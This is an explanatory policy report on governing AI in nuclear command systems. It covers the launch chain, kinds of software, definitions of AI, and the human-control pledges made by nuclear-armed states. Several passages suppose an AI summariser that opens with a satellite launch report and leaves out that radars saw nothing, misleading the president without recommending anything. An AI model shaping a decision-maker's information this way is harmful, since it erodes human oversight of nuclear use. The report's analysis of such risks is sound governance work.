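# Conceptual, institutional and implementation challenges to governing AI in nuclear forces

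## Nuclear command systems and the three challenges to governing AI in them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn a government of attack, support its leader's decision and carry orders to its nuclear forces. Nuclear-armed states are modernising these systems and adding artificial intelligence (AI) to some of them. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), by three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found no governance framework devoted to the subject, only passages in wider texts on nuclear risk or military AI.

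Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, and diplomats call these five the P5. The other four, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, are outside the treaty. NPT members hold a conference to review the treaty about every five years. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) estimates that the nine states had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. About 4,012 of these were deployed, and just over half of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles kept at high alert.

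No two of the nine command systems are alike. The United States and Russia run large networks dating from the Cold War, each under a single decision-maker. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, China has a simpler system with less old hardware to work around, while India and Pakistan have smaller, more centralised structures under collective bodies. Far more is public about the American system than about the rest. It consists of roughly 250 separate systems and must meet two conflicting demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe as "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without that order.

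### A suspected attack, step by step

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, draws on official handbooks, earlier studies and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what would happen in the United States if Russia launched missiles from its silos. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would process the data and send it to three command centres: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The satellites, radars and data processing make up early warning, where software already does much of the initial sorting. Saltini and colleagues expect newer AI models to help distinguish threats from normal activity, and real warheads from decoys.

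Duty teams at NORAD and STRATCOM would then state how confident they are that an attack is under way. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts could also detect long-range missiles as they climb into view. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the military calls this use of two independent sources that work on different physical principles "dual phenomenology". Something that causes an error in a heat sensor is unlikely to affect a radar in the same way. AI could save time by merging the two streams into one assessment, but an officer looking at a single merged score might no longer notice that only one of the two sensors has detected anything.

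Published accounts differ on how strict the two-sensor rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems detect a threat. In Knight-Boyle's account, the president could hear of a possible attack within minutes of launch and could order a response before the radars had reported. The two accounts may use "alert" for different stages.

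The next step is a conference, which Robert Kehler, a former commander of STRATCOM, described to Knight-Boyle as a "graduated set of activities that occur from the bottom up": advisers first try to confirm what is happening, more senior people join, and the president comes in if the matter warrants it. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably bring the president in immediately. The participants rely on decision-support software, which gathers, ranks or summarises information, or proposes options, for a human decision-maker. Existing tools compute trajectories, likely impact points and the time left, and check the tracks against intelligence databases. AI could also recommend courses of action.

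When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon command center convenes a formal decision conference. Only the president can give the order, and no one else has to agree. The president can wait, ask STRATCOM for a new option, or pick a prepared one from the "black book", which a military aide carries in a briefcase. Planners can design a small new strike fairly quickly, though lawyers still review it, but a crisis would leave no time to design one with hundreds of weapons. Here too, planners could use AI to keep generating and re-ranking targets and strike options as intelligence arrives.

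To order a launch, the president reads out a code that proves his identity. The command center converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and could send it within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. Launching land-based missiles then depends on a vote among crews, with five two-officer crews for each squadron of 50 missiles. Submarines would be ready to fire about 15 minutes after receiving the order. Pre-programmed software already helps to compose the message. AI could also route it through a damaged network faster than any human operator.

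The chain ends with the delivery systems (missiles, submarines and bombers), where AI could help with guidance and navigation. AI also has routine uses all along the chain, such as predicting when equipment needs repair. In February 2025 about 30 specialists and officials met in Washington to sort these uses by risk, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records the result. They worried little about maintenance, or about early warning that used older, rule-based software. They worried more about planning, targeting and decision support, because good data are scarce, the stakes are high and people may have no time to check the output.

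### Launch on warning and the shortage of time

A missile launched from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine close to shore could arrive in about half that time. In its briefing on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

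The deadline is tight because of a posture that analysts call launch on warning, under which a state can launch its missiles after it detects an attack and before the warheads arrive. Silos do not move, so an attacker can aim at them, and a government that wants to use the missiles inside may feel that it has to launch them before they are destroyed. Bombers can leave their bases and submarines can hide, so a president who relies on them can wait. US departments tend to prefer the phrase "launch under attack", reasoning that several independent sensors would have confirmed the attack. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) call that phrase misleading in a second SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, because the missiles would still leave before anything had exploded.

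Critics of the posture cite several false warnings that the United States received during the Cold War, and argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Its defenders reply that having the option to launch promptly does not oblige a president to use it, that no president is likely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The disagreement depends on how leaders would behave under pressure that almost none of them has experienced.

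Other states face the same time pressure. Outside analysts attribute a similar posture to Russia, and the United States has said that China may be moving towards one. India and Pakistan have even less time to decide because they are neighbours. After India fired BrahMos cruise missiles in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

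Speed is therefore the main attraction of AI in nuclear command systems. Software that shortens the analysis could give the leader more minutes to think. But some participants at the Washington meeting feared that faster analysis would instead encourage faster decisions and raise the tempo of a conflict. They also noted that a state can gain decision time by other means, including changes of doctrine.

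### Three kinds of software

"AI" covers programs that work very differently, and states have no common vocabulary for deciding which of them to regulate. The oldest kind follows rules that people write, such as raising an alert if a heat signature exceeds a set threshold and the track follows a set curve. SIPRI (2024) traces such programs in American and Soviet command systems back to the Cold War. They are predictable, and an engineer can inspect every step, but they work poorly in situations their programmers did not foresee.

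In machine learning, developers run an algorithm over a large set of examples instead of writing the rules themselves. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the answers the developers want. The finished model then applies those parameters to new data. This works well for finding a missile launcher in a satellite image, because there are many examples to train on. Real nuclear crises are rare, so a model that has to recognise one has little training data. Even specialists often cannot fully explain why a model produced a particular output.

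General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, use machine learning on a much larger scale. A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, images or other data, and anyone with access to it can then adapt it to a specialized task with far less data and money. This makes civilian and military technology harder to separate. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan cite China's People's Liberation Army, which in 2024 adapted a publicly available language model from the American company Meta for military intelligence analysis.

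Participants at the Washington meeting concluded that the United States uses rule-based programs at several points in its nuclear forces and is probably exploring machine learning. They could not say whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text or images.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of how far to trust such software borrow the engineering phrase "human in the loop", which means that the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person can intervene to stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody authorises the action and nobody can stop it. In their pledges, states favour the phrase "human control", which is broader and has no agreed definition. The second SIPRI report notes that each country understands it differently, perhaps as "in the loop" or perhaps as "on the loop".

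The loop terms describe one action at a time, but the launch chain contains many. A president could be in the loop for the order itself even if software had decided which signals counted as a threat, which reports reached the conference and which options were listed first. The terms also do not account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, because a person who authorises whatever the screen recommends still counts as a human in the loop.

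### What governance can consist of

A state can bind itself through national policy. The US Congress did so in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. States can also make joint political pledges, which have no legal force. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) issue such pledges. Treaties such as the NPT legally bind their parties. Technical standards set more detailed requirements, such as how engineers must test a system before anyone relies on it. Verification, which includes inspection, is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. Where verification is not possible, states can use confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines or notifications, meant to reduce misunderstanding.

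States could use some of these tools to set a red line, a use of AI that they declare they will not allow. No such red line yet legally binds the nuclear-armed states. Cortino and Murphy observe that no legal framework commits these states to keeping a human in the loop.

In the first of the two SIPRI papers, Su and colleagues sort the obstacles into three groups. The conceptual challenge is that AI is an ambiguous, general-purpose technology, so states lack shared terms for it, and a rule that suits one nuclear system may not suit another. The political and institutional challenge is that nuclear-armed states see possible benefits in AI, guard their programmes closely and have not agreed on a forum for negotiations. The implementation challenge is that AI need not change a weapon system's appearance, so it is extremely hard to verify whether a state is using it, let alone how much it shaped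 a decision.

The conceptual, institutional and implementation challenges are connected. Inspectors cannot check compliance with a limit that nobody has defined, and a government has little reason to accept a limit if it cannot tell whether its rivals observe it.

### Secrecy and the kinds of evidence

Secrecy makes all three challenges hard to study. SIPRI's 2024 paper calls public information on plans for AI in nuclear forces "severely limited", and even careful authors fill the gaps by inference. For example, Saltini and colleagues discuss a data link that BAE Systems is developing for the US Navy. Although the company does not mention AI, they infer from the link's technical specifications, STRATCOM's published priorities and hints in a policy review that the next version will probably include it. They may well be right, but a reader could easily mistake this forecast about procurement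 for a report of something that exists.

The kind of evidence behind a claim therefore matters. A contract or budget line can show that a government is paying for a system, but not how officers use it. Official statements and votes show what states will say and support in public, but they are poor evidence of what their engineers build. The record of past false alarms comes from real crises, though mostly with older machines. Experiments can test current models and volunteers under controlled conditions, but without the stakes of a real nuclear decision. Studies of verification and safety engineering mostly draw on warheads, reactors or aircraft, so researchers still need to show that their methods work for software inside a classified network.

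## What is known about AI in nuclear systems, and why it is hard to define

A statement that a country "uses AI" in its nuclear forces may refer to a system in service, a plan that a government has announced or funded, or an analyst's judgement that the technology would be useful there. Published surveys often list all three together. The systems in service are mostly old automation. Newer AI appears mainly in plans and experiments, and mostly in work far from the launch decision, such as maintenance.

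### Automation before modern AI

The United States has automated parts of its warning system since the 1950s. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, starts with SAGE, an air-defence network whose large computers processed radar data, tracked aircraft and guided interceptors towards them. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which dates from the same decade, used automatic signal processing to pick possible missiles out of cluttered radar returns, a task too difficult for unaided operators. From 1970, the Defense Support Program satellites similarly used infrared light to separate missile plumes from the background.

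The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack killed the leadership in Moscow. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on in advance. Sensors would then register the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If explosions had occurred and the links were dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets. These carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew across the country. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version with no people in it. Perimeter went on duty in 1985, and the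 commander of Russia's missile forces stated in 2011 that it still existed. Its present software and the exact role of its crew are secret.

Perimeter could move a launch decision from the head of state to a handful of officers using only simple sensors and fixed conditions, without machine learning. Those officers would have known little beyond what the equipment showed them. A rule that covered only modern AI would not apply to it.

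### The United States

American commanders talk openly about adding newer AI but have given few details about where they would use it. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which implies that a gap remained. By January 2026, according to Hays, STRATCOM had begun to explore such uses, but the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In November, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described the existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with AI as a possible improvement.

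Some experiments with AI come close to the launch chain. The Missile Defense Agency has tried algorithms that help tell missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings, and military researchers are exploring AI that could distinguish real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Air Force is building the Advanced Battle Management System, which uses AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Hays considers the system's methods relevant to future nuclear command, but notes that the Air Force has not formally brought the system into nuclear operations.

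It is hard to tell from a budget whether AI spending is for nuclear systems. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, planned to spend about $700 million over five years on labelling images to train AI. A model trained on labelled pictures of missile launchers could support a conventional strike, a nuclear target list or the monitoring of a treaty, and the budget line does not show which use is intended.

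The clearest plans concern laboratories and maintenance. In January 2025, OpenAI announced a partnership to give up to 15,000 researchers at the US national laboratories access to its models, one of which would run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Part of that work concerns nuclear weapons security. The Air Force maintains its ageing Minuteman III missiles using data from about 60 disconnected systems. It wants a single AI interface to all of them, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* (August 2026).

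*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) has a much longer American list, but many entries rest on inference. For example, Saalman reports signs that the B-52 bomber uses AI in maintenance, intelligence-gathering and communications, and reasons that the B-2 probably does too because it needs similar capabilities. However, Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in the Trident submarine missile, and describes the Minuteman III missile's guidance as sophisticated but unable to learn or adapt as an AI system would.

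### China and India

Contracts provide the firmest evidence on China. In 2020, units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state aerospace institutes ordered software to analyse satellite images, combine data from several sensors and control satellites. That November, the PLA's Strategic Support Force reportedly bought an AI-based "early warning platform". The platform warns of cyberattacks, but in a list of contracts it could be mistaken for a missile-warning system. Satellite demonstrations followed in 2022. In April, Chinese engineers equipped the Jilin-1 observation satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision, and a month later another AI-equipped satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier. Neither satellite is a nuclear system, although images from either could help with nuclear targeting.

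The evidence for AI in China's nuclear weapons is weaker than Saalman's executive summary suggests. The summary lists guidance for the DF-26 missile and decision-making aids for two bombers among the AI functions that China has integrated. In the body of the study, however, Saalman writes only that AI "has the potential to enhance" missile guidance and that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". Chinese discussions of AI do not mention the country's submarine-launched missiles. Chinese white papers do not resolve the uncertainty, since most information about how the command system works still comes from secondary sources.

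Indian officials have published less. The government's main public account of its nuclear command structure dates from 2003, and a July 2022 Ministry of Defence report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear". But two uses are on record. In February 2025, the director of a state missile laboratory announced that the laboratory was using AI to streamline the production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. India's Rafale aircraft, which can carry nuclear weapons, have a French AI component that speeds up the processing of aerial images. For India's older Mirage aircraft, Saalman can only infer from France's upgrades to its own Mirages.

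### Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

Beyond Perimeter, the best-documented Russian case is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. President Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that its tests were nearly complete. "Autonomously" may mean only that it can steer itself across an ocean without a radio link, not that software would decide to attack. SIPRI's 2024 paper also mentions reports of AI control software for the S-500 air-defence system. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry, however, argue that current models are too opaque and too hard to control, and that this is a major constraint on using them in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles.

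Elsewhere, the evidence is limited to stated aims and related military projects. In August 2024 the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un urged engineers to put AI into the nuclear torpedoes they were developing. Pakistan's air force has a research centre for machine learning, but SIPRI found no reliable information on whether its work concerns aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. Britain's defence ministry is working with companies on AI-enhanced training simulations and on language models for cyber defence. In France, the atomic energy commission and the arms manufacturer Thales are developing models for military intelligence and faster command. Neither Britain nor France has described these as nuclear projects. Israel has used AI in its war in Gaza, but it does not officially confirm that it has nuclear weapons, let alone disclose how it commands them.

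### What open sources cannot show

None of these surveys documents a trained model for judging whether a missile attack is under way, or for carrying launch orders, in any of the nine states. Perhaps no state has one. SIPRI cites experts who expect governments to stay with rule-based software in nuclear systems because the consequences of failure are so grave, and newer models would require extensive changes to old equipment. But a state could have such a model and keep it secret, and open sources are not enough to tell whether any state does.

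Outsiders cannot compare countries by counting their reported uses of AI in nuclear systems. Saalman finds far more official material on the United States than on China, which comes "a distant second", and Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject. A long list of American uses may therefore reflect openness more than heavier use. Open governments can also become less open. The United States published no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is unclear how much of the 2022 version still applies.

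Contracts seldom show whether the supplier delivered the product or whether the military kept it. Company claims are even harder to assess. Rhombus Power, an American firm, claims to have alerted US government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. If it did, a commercial AI product already contributes to missile warning in some form, but outsiders cannot check the claim because the customers are unnamed.

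### No agreed line between automation and AI

Better access to information would not settle every question, because some of the uncertainty comes from how AI is defined. Hays and SIPRI agree on what the Cold War warning computers did but classify them differently. Hays calls them automation and describes today's AI as "of an entirely different order of speed and scope", while SIPRI calls such programs rule-based AI. The United States has therefore had AI in its early warning systems for decades under SIPRI's definition, but is still exploring the idea under Hays's.

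SIPRI acknowledges that there is no universally agreed definition of AI. It uses a simplified version of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which covers machines that "infer" from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition could include almost all warning software or very little of it, depending on whether applying a fixed formula counts as inferring.

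### Different meanings of NC3

States also draw the boundaries of nuclear command in different places. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review gives NC3 five functions: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting nuclear plans, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. The US Air Force's "NC3 weapon system" is much narrower, consisting of terminals, radios and related equipment. China's November 2025 white paper lists "strategic early warning" and "command and control" as separate capabilities. India's 2003 document is mostly about people: a Political Council under the prime minister, which alone can authorise nuclear use, and an Executive Council that advises and carries out directives.

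A promise to limit "AI in NC3" could therefore cover satellites in one country and only the leader's decision in another. Specialists also disagree about what NC3 includes. Su and colleagues treat early warning as separate from NC3, while SIPRI, in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), counts early threat detection as a possible part of it.

### Models that move from civilian to military use

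The PLA built a tool for intelligence analysis and decision support from Meta's Llama, which shows how little now separates a civilian model from a military one. Nothing public links the tool to nuclear command. It matters for governance because a model can be moved from one use to another cheaply, without a purchase of special hardware or materials that others could notice.

Other militaries and other parts of the PLA do the same with commercial products. PLA researchers have connected an experimental military system to Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, two Chinese chatbots, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. The PLA also uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat support. In the United States, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit used commercial machine-learning technology to build an underwater threat detection system in one year.

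Rules that apply to particular models are hard to design because the same model may draft letters in one office and summarise intelligence in the next. Regulating each use instead avoids this problem, but whoever enforces the rules has to know how the model is being used.

### Conventional systems that affect nuclear forces

Many conventional systems share equipment with nuclear ones, an overlap specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks, and their data can activate missile defences. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with conventional or nuclear warheads. An attacker fighting a conventional war might use AI in a cyberattack on a shared satellite, and the victim might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

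AI can also threaten nuclear weapons from outside. Mobile launchers and submarines survive because an enemy cannot find them, and machine learning is good at finding things in large volumes of images or sonar recordings. Chen and Zhu, two scholars at Tsinghua University whose 2018 report Saalman summarises, wrote that American technology for tracking mobile launchers had increased Chinese and Russian fears for their ability to retaliate. They argued that even without destroying that ability, AI could weaken confidence in it enough to make leaders consider striking first. But the report also argues that better reconnaissance might give governments that distrust each other more reliable information about what a rival is doing, and that a country can respond to the threat by hardening its silos.

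The danger depends on the size of the arsenal. SIPRI's 2025 paper concludes that large, varied nuclear forces will probably remain fairly secure in the near term, because an attacker would still have to destroy submarines at sea, fields of silos and several airbases. Smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. Ukraine has already used AI-enabled drones, which rules about AI inside nuclear systems would not have covered, to strike Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

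### Three programs and three definitions

The practical effect of a definition is easier to see with particular software. Suppose that a warning centre runs three programs:

- A threshold detector raises an alarm when a spot in a satellite's infrared image stays brighter than a fixed value for five readings in a row.
- A classifier, which engineers have trained on recordings of launches, forest fires and reflections, gives each bright spot a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm above 0.9.
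- A summariser, built on a general-purpose language model, turns the alarms and other messages into a short text for the duty officer.

| Definition of AI | Threshold detector | Classifier | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| By technique: software that learns from data | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| By computing power: training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Outside | Outside | Inside only with a very large model |
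| By function: software that detects or assesses an attack | Inside | Inside | Disputed |

The definition by technique excludes the threshold detector, even though its alarm may give the same operator the same warning as the classifier's. The boundary is also unclear, because an engineer may set the detector's threshold by fitting it to past recordings. One number in the program then comes from data, which may or may not count as learning. States could widen the definition to include rule-based programs, as SIPRI does, but it would then cover much of the ordinary software in a command system.

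A US executive order of October 2023, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, used both capability and computing power to identify the AI models it covered. It singled out models that could, for example, make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it required companies to report on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The capability test concerned what a model might help someone to build, which is irrelevant to a classifier that recognises missile plumes. A test of performance would fit warning software better, but defining AI as doing a task that people cannot do unaided would include the radar processing of the 1950s.

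Computing power is easier to quantify, but it leaves out most of what matters here. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters times the number of text fragments it learns from. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on a trillion fragments would need about 8 × 10²² operations, roughly 1,300 times below the order's threshold. Such a model could write the summaries. The classifier might need far less computing power still, although it has the most direct influence on whether anyone believes that an attack is under way. Su and colleagues add that such technical ceilings quickly become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from smaller models.

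Defining AI by function comes closest to capturing the nuclear danger, because it covers both the detector and the classifier. The summariser is a harder case. SIPRI's 2025 paper divides decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict events and those that recommend actions, and the summariser only describes. But satellites might report a launch when the radars, which should have detected something by then, have detected nothing. A summary that opened with the launch and omitted the radars would then change what the president hears without recommending anything. SIPRI says more generally that phrasing and layout can lead a decision-maker towards escalation.

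A purely functional definition also includes the old threshold detector, which few people want to remove, so a rule would still have to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of doing the job. Hays's table of risks does this by combining function with software quality. The table rates threat assessment as high risk when it relies on "opaque or unverified models" and shortens the time for human decisions. It rates automated sorting of information in command centres as medium risk and predictive maintenance as low risk. Under this scheme, a poorly understood classifier would be high risk, the summariser would be medium risk, and a well-tested detector could stay. Combining the criteria works better than using any one alone, though people could then disagree about what counts as "opaque" or "unverified".

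### A general principle plus red lines

Su and colleagues propose a two-tier approach to work around the definitional problem. All nuclear-armed states would first accept the general principle that humans keep control of nuclear decisions. They would then use regular talks or voluntary exchanges of information to identify the nuclear systems in which advanced AI worries them most, and agree technical red lines for those systems. Coordinated national rules would cover conventional systems that affect nuclear forces, such as missile defences and underwater or space surveillance. The approach resembles proposals in United Nations talks to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Su and colleagues argue that it would keep the rules relevant however the technology develops.

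Red lines that describe what must or must not happen can avoid the difficulties in the table above, all of which a rule such as "No AI in missile warning" would bring back. For example, states could require that reports from satellites and radars reach the duty officer separately and unaltered. That requirement would apply equally to the detector, the classifier and the summariser, so nobody would have to decide which of them is AI. Red lines worded this way could also cover Perimeter, which a rule about machine learning would miss, and specify what Poseidon may do without contact with its commanders.

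Naming systems also helps with the different meanings of NC3, since each state would list actual equipment instead of relying on a shared abbreviation. But the lists would be hard to compare, because the United States has described many of its systems in public, while India has published little beyond the membership of its councils. A government that names the systems it worries about also shows its rivals its weak points. The approach therefore requires more openness at the start than most of the nine states have shown so far.

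General-purpose models pose a different problem for lists, because a language model could enter a command centre as part of an office software package and never be listed as a nuclear system. Red lines would have to apply to any software that handles information on its way from the sensor to the person who decides.

The proposal is least convincing on conventional forces. Militaries want AI for finding targets, tracking submarines and intercepting missiles because it helps them fight conventional wars, and few will give that up to reassure a rival about its nuclear deterrent. An agreement that excluded these systems would be easier to reach, but it would not cover the uses of AI that Chen and Zhu feared most.

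## What nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted some version of the principle that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus". The consensus is loose partly because the promises cover different steps between warning and launch. Some include the information that reaches a leader, others cover only the leader's decision, and one covers only how the order is carried out.

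Suppose the warning-centre summariser produces a text that opens with a launch reported by satellites but omits that radars have detected nothing. A duty officer forwards the text, and the president reads it and orders a strike, which launch crews carry out. People made and executed the decision, so a pledge that covers only those two steps would not restrict the model.

### Pledges that cover the information leaders receive

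France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest joint promise in July 2022, just before an NPT review conference. Their working paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), commits them to maintaining "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the decision itself to the information a leader receives before making it. The pledge therefore covers the AI summary given to the president if writing it is an action "critical" to informing the decision. The three governments did not list the critical actions. More than three years later, Su and colleagues found that states had not fully explained which ones they would keep under human control.

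Taken literally, the promise would cover far more than the three governments can have meant. Automatic processing of satellite data, for example, is surely critical to informing the president, although nobody checks each measurement first. But the working paper describes the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", which implies that its sponsors think existing automation complies. They must therefore accept that software can perform some critical steps as long as people control the overall process. A government could defend the AI summary in the same way, since an officer forwarded it.

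The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the paper, which makes the promise more robust because it applies to both old rule-based programs and new language models. The three governments also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. In the first of their two SIPRI papers, Su and colleagues read the two commitments together as pointing towards restraint in adopting AI. But the promise about time could also support faster adoption, since an AI summary that takes ten seconds to read leaves the president more time to think.

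The Biden administration used stronger words in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, no AI summary should reach the president until a person has authorised it.

It is unclear what that person has to authorise. The Department of Defense's 2012 definition of the phrase, which the Arms Control Association cites, concerns weapons that need a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. A summary has no target, so the definition does not settle whether the officer must approve sending the text, its wording, or its agreement with the underlying data. If approving that it be sent is enough, an officer who never opened the radar reports would satisfy the policy.

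Even so, this is a higher standard than the United States applies to conventional weapons, for which a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials largely avoid the word "control". Su and colleagues explain that constant human control of a weapon from launch to impact is nearly impossible in practice.

In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the nuclear promise in its national report to the NPT review conference. With no new posture review, the report is the clearest sign that the policy survived the change of president. It promises to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use, but leaves out the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". Dropping "critical" means officials can no longer exempt a summary by calling it not critical, but dropping "all actions"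 means one person somewhere in the process might be enough. The omission may be only an editorial cut, but a lawyer could use it to argue for a stricter or a looser reading of the promise.

### Pledges that cover only the decision

When President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they endorsed the principle of "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' published accounts of the meeting include these words, but neither extends the principle to informing or executing the decision. The principle therefore does not cover the AI summary, because a human president still decided. The two leaders also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully, but did not name any use they would avoid.

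India made a similar promise in February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. In its written statement, India (2026) acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions" and declared that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". The Arms Control Association instead quotes Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri as promising that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Misri may have departed from the written text when speaking. The second version is broader because decisions "regarding" nuclear weapons could include raising the alert level or moving missiles out of storage.

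Neither version covers the summary that the decision-makers read. India's written promise applies to the Political Council, which decides, and not to the Executive Council, which advises it. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) calls the promise "direct and unambiguous", and it is unambiguous about who decides. Ballawar, a former foreign ministry analyst, adds that heavy automation would undermine a doctrine of no first use, which depends on deliberate political authorisation.

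Pakistan noted in a submission to the United Nations on military AI that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It supported that principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but did not describe its own procedures. Pakistan's wording includes "meaningful", which is absent from the American, British, French, Chinese and Indian promises. This wording would restrict a model that summarises information for leaders if meaningful control requires that leaders can find out what a summary omits, but not if it requires only that they are free to refuse.

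Britain's own policy, set out in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, is to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The second phrase allows for AI in those systems. A prime minister who read an AI summary would still have political control of the weapons, so the policy does not restrict such summaries. A month later, Britain accepted a wider obligation when it joined the French and American working paper.

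### A law about carrying out the order

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 is the only one of these promises that a legislature has passed. Under it, US policy is that AI should not compromise certain nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This principle covers the steps in the launch chain after the president gives the order, such as the crews' comparison of codes and their votes to launch. Software that fired a missile as soon as a valid message arrived would violate it. The principle does not affect the AI summary, which is used before the order.

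The promise is weaker than its legal form suggests. "Should not compromise" is a statement of policy that leaves officials to judge what counts as a compromise. In 2023, members of Congress had introduced a more concrete bill that would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. That bill also covered only the launch, not the advice that comes before it.

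### The broad statements of China and Russia

China addressed human control again in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, declaring that humans should "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording does not single out nuclear weapons, and its stated purpose is to stop a machine or an officer from acting without permission. The AI summary poses a different danger, which is that an authorised leader acts on a misleading account. China's wording would restrict the summary only if warning software counts as a "relevant weapons system".

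Russia was slower to make a promise about human control of nuclear weapons. In a newspaper interview in December 2024, General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use them. He said his forces had not yet fully studied the AI they were introducing, even for some routine tasks. His judgement was based on the state of the technology, so it could change as the technology improves.

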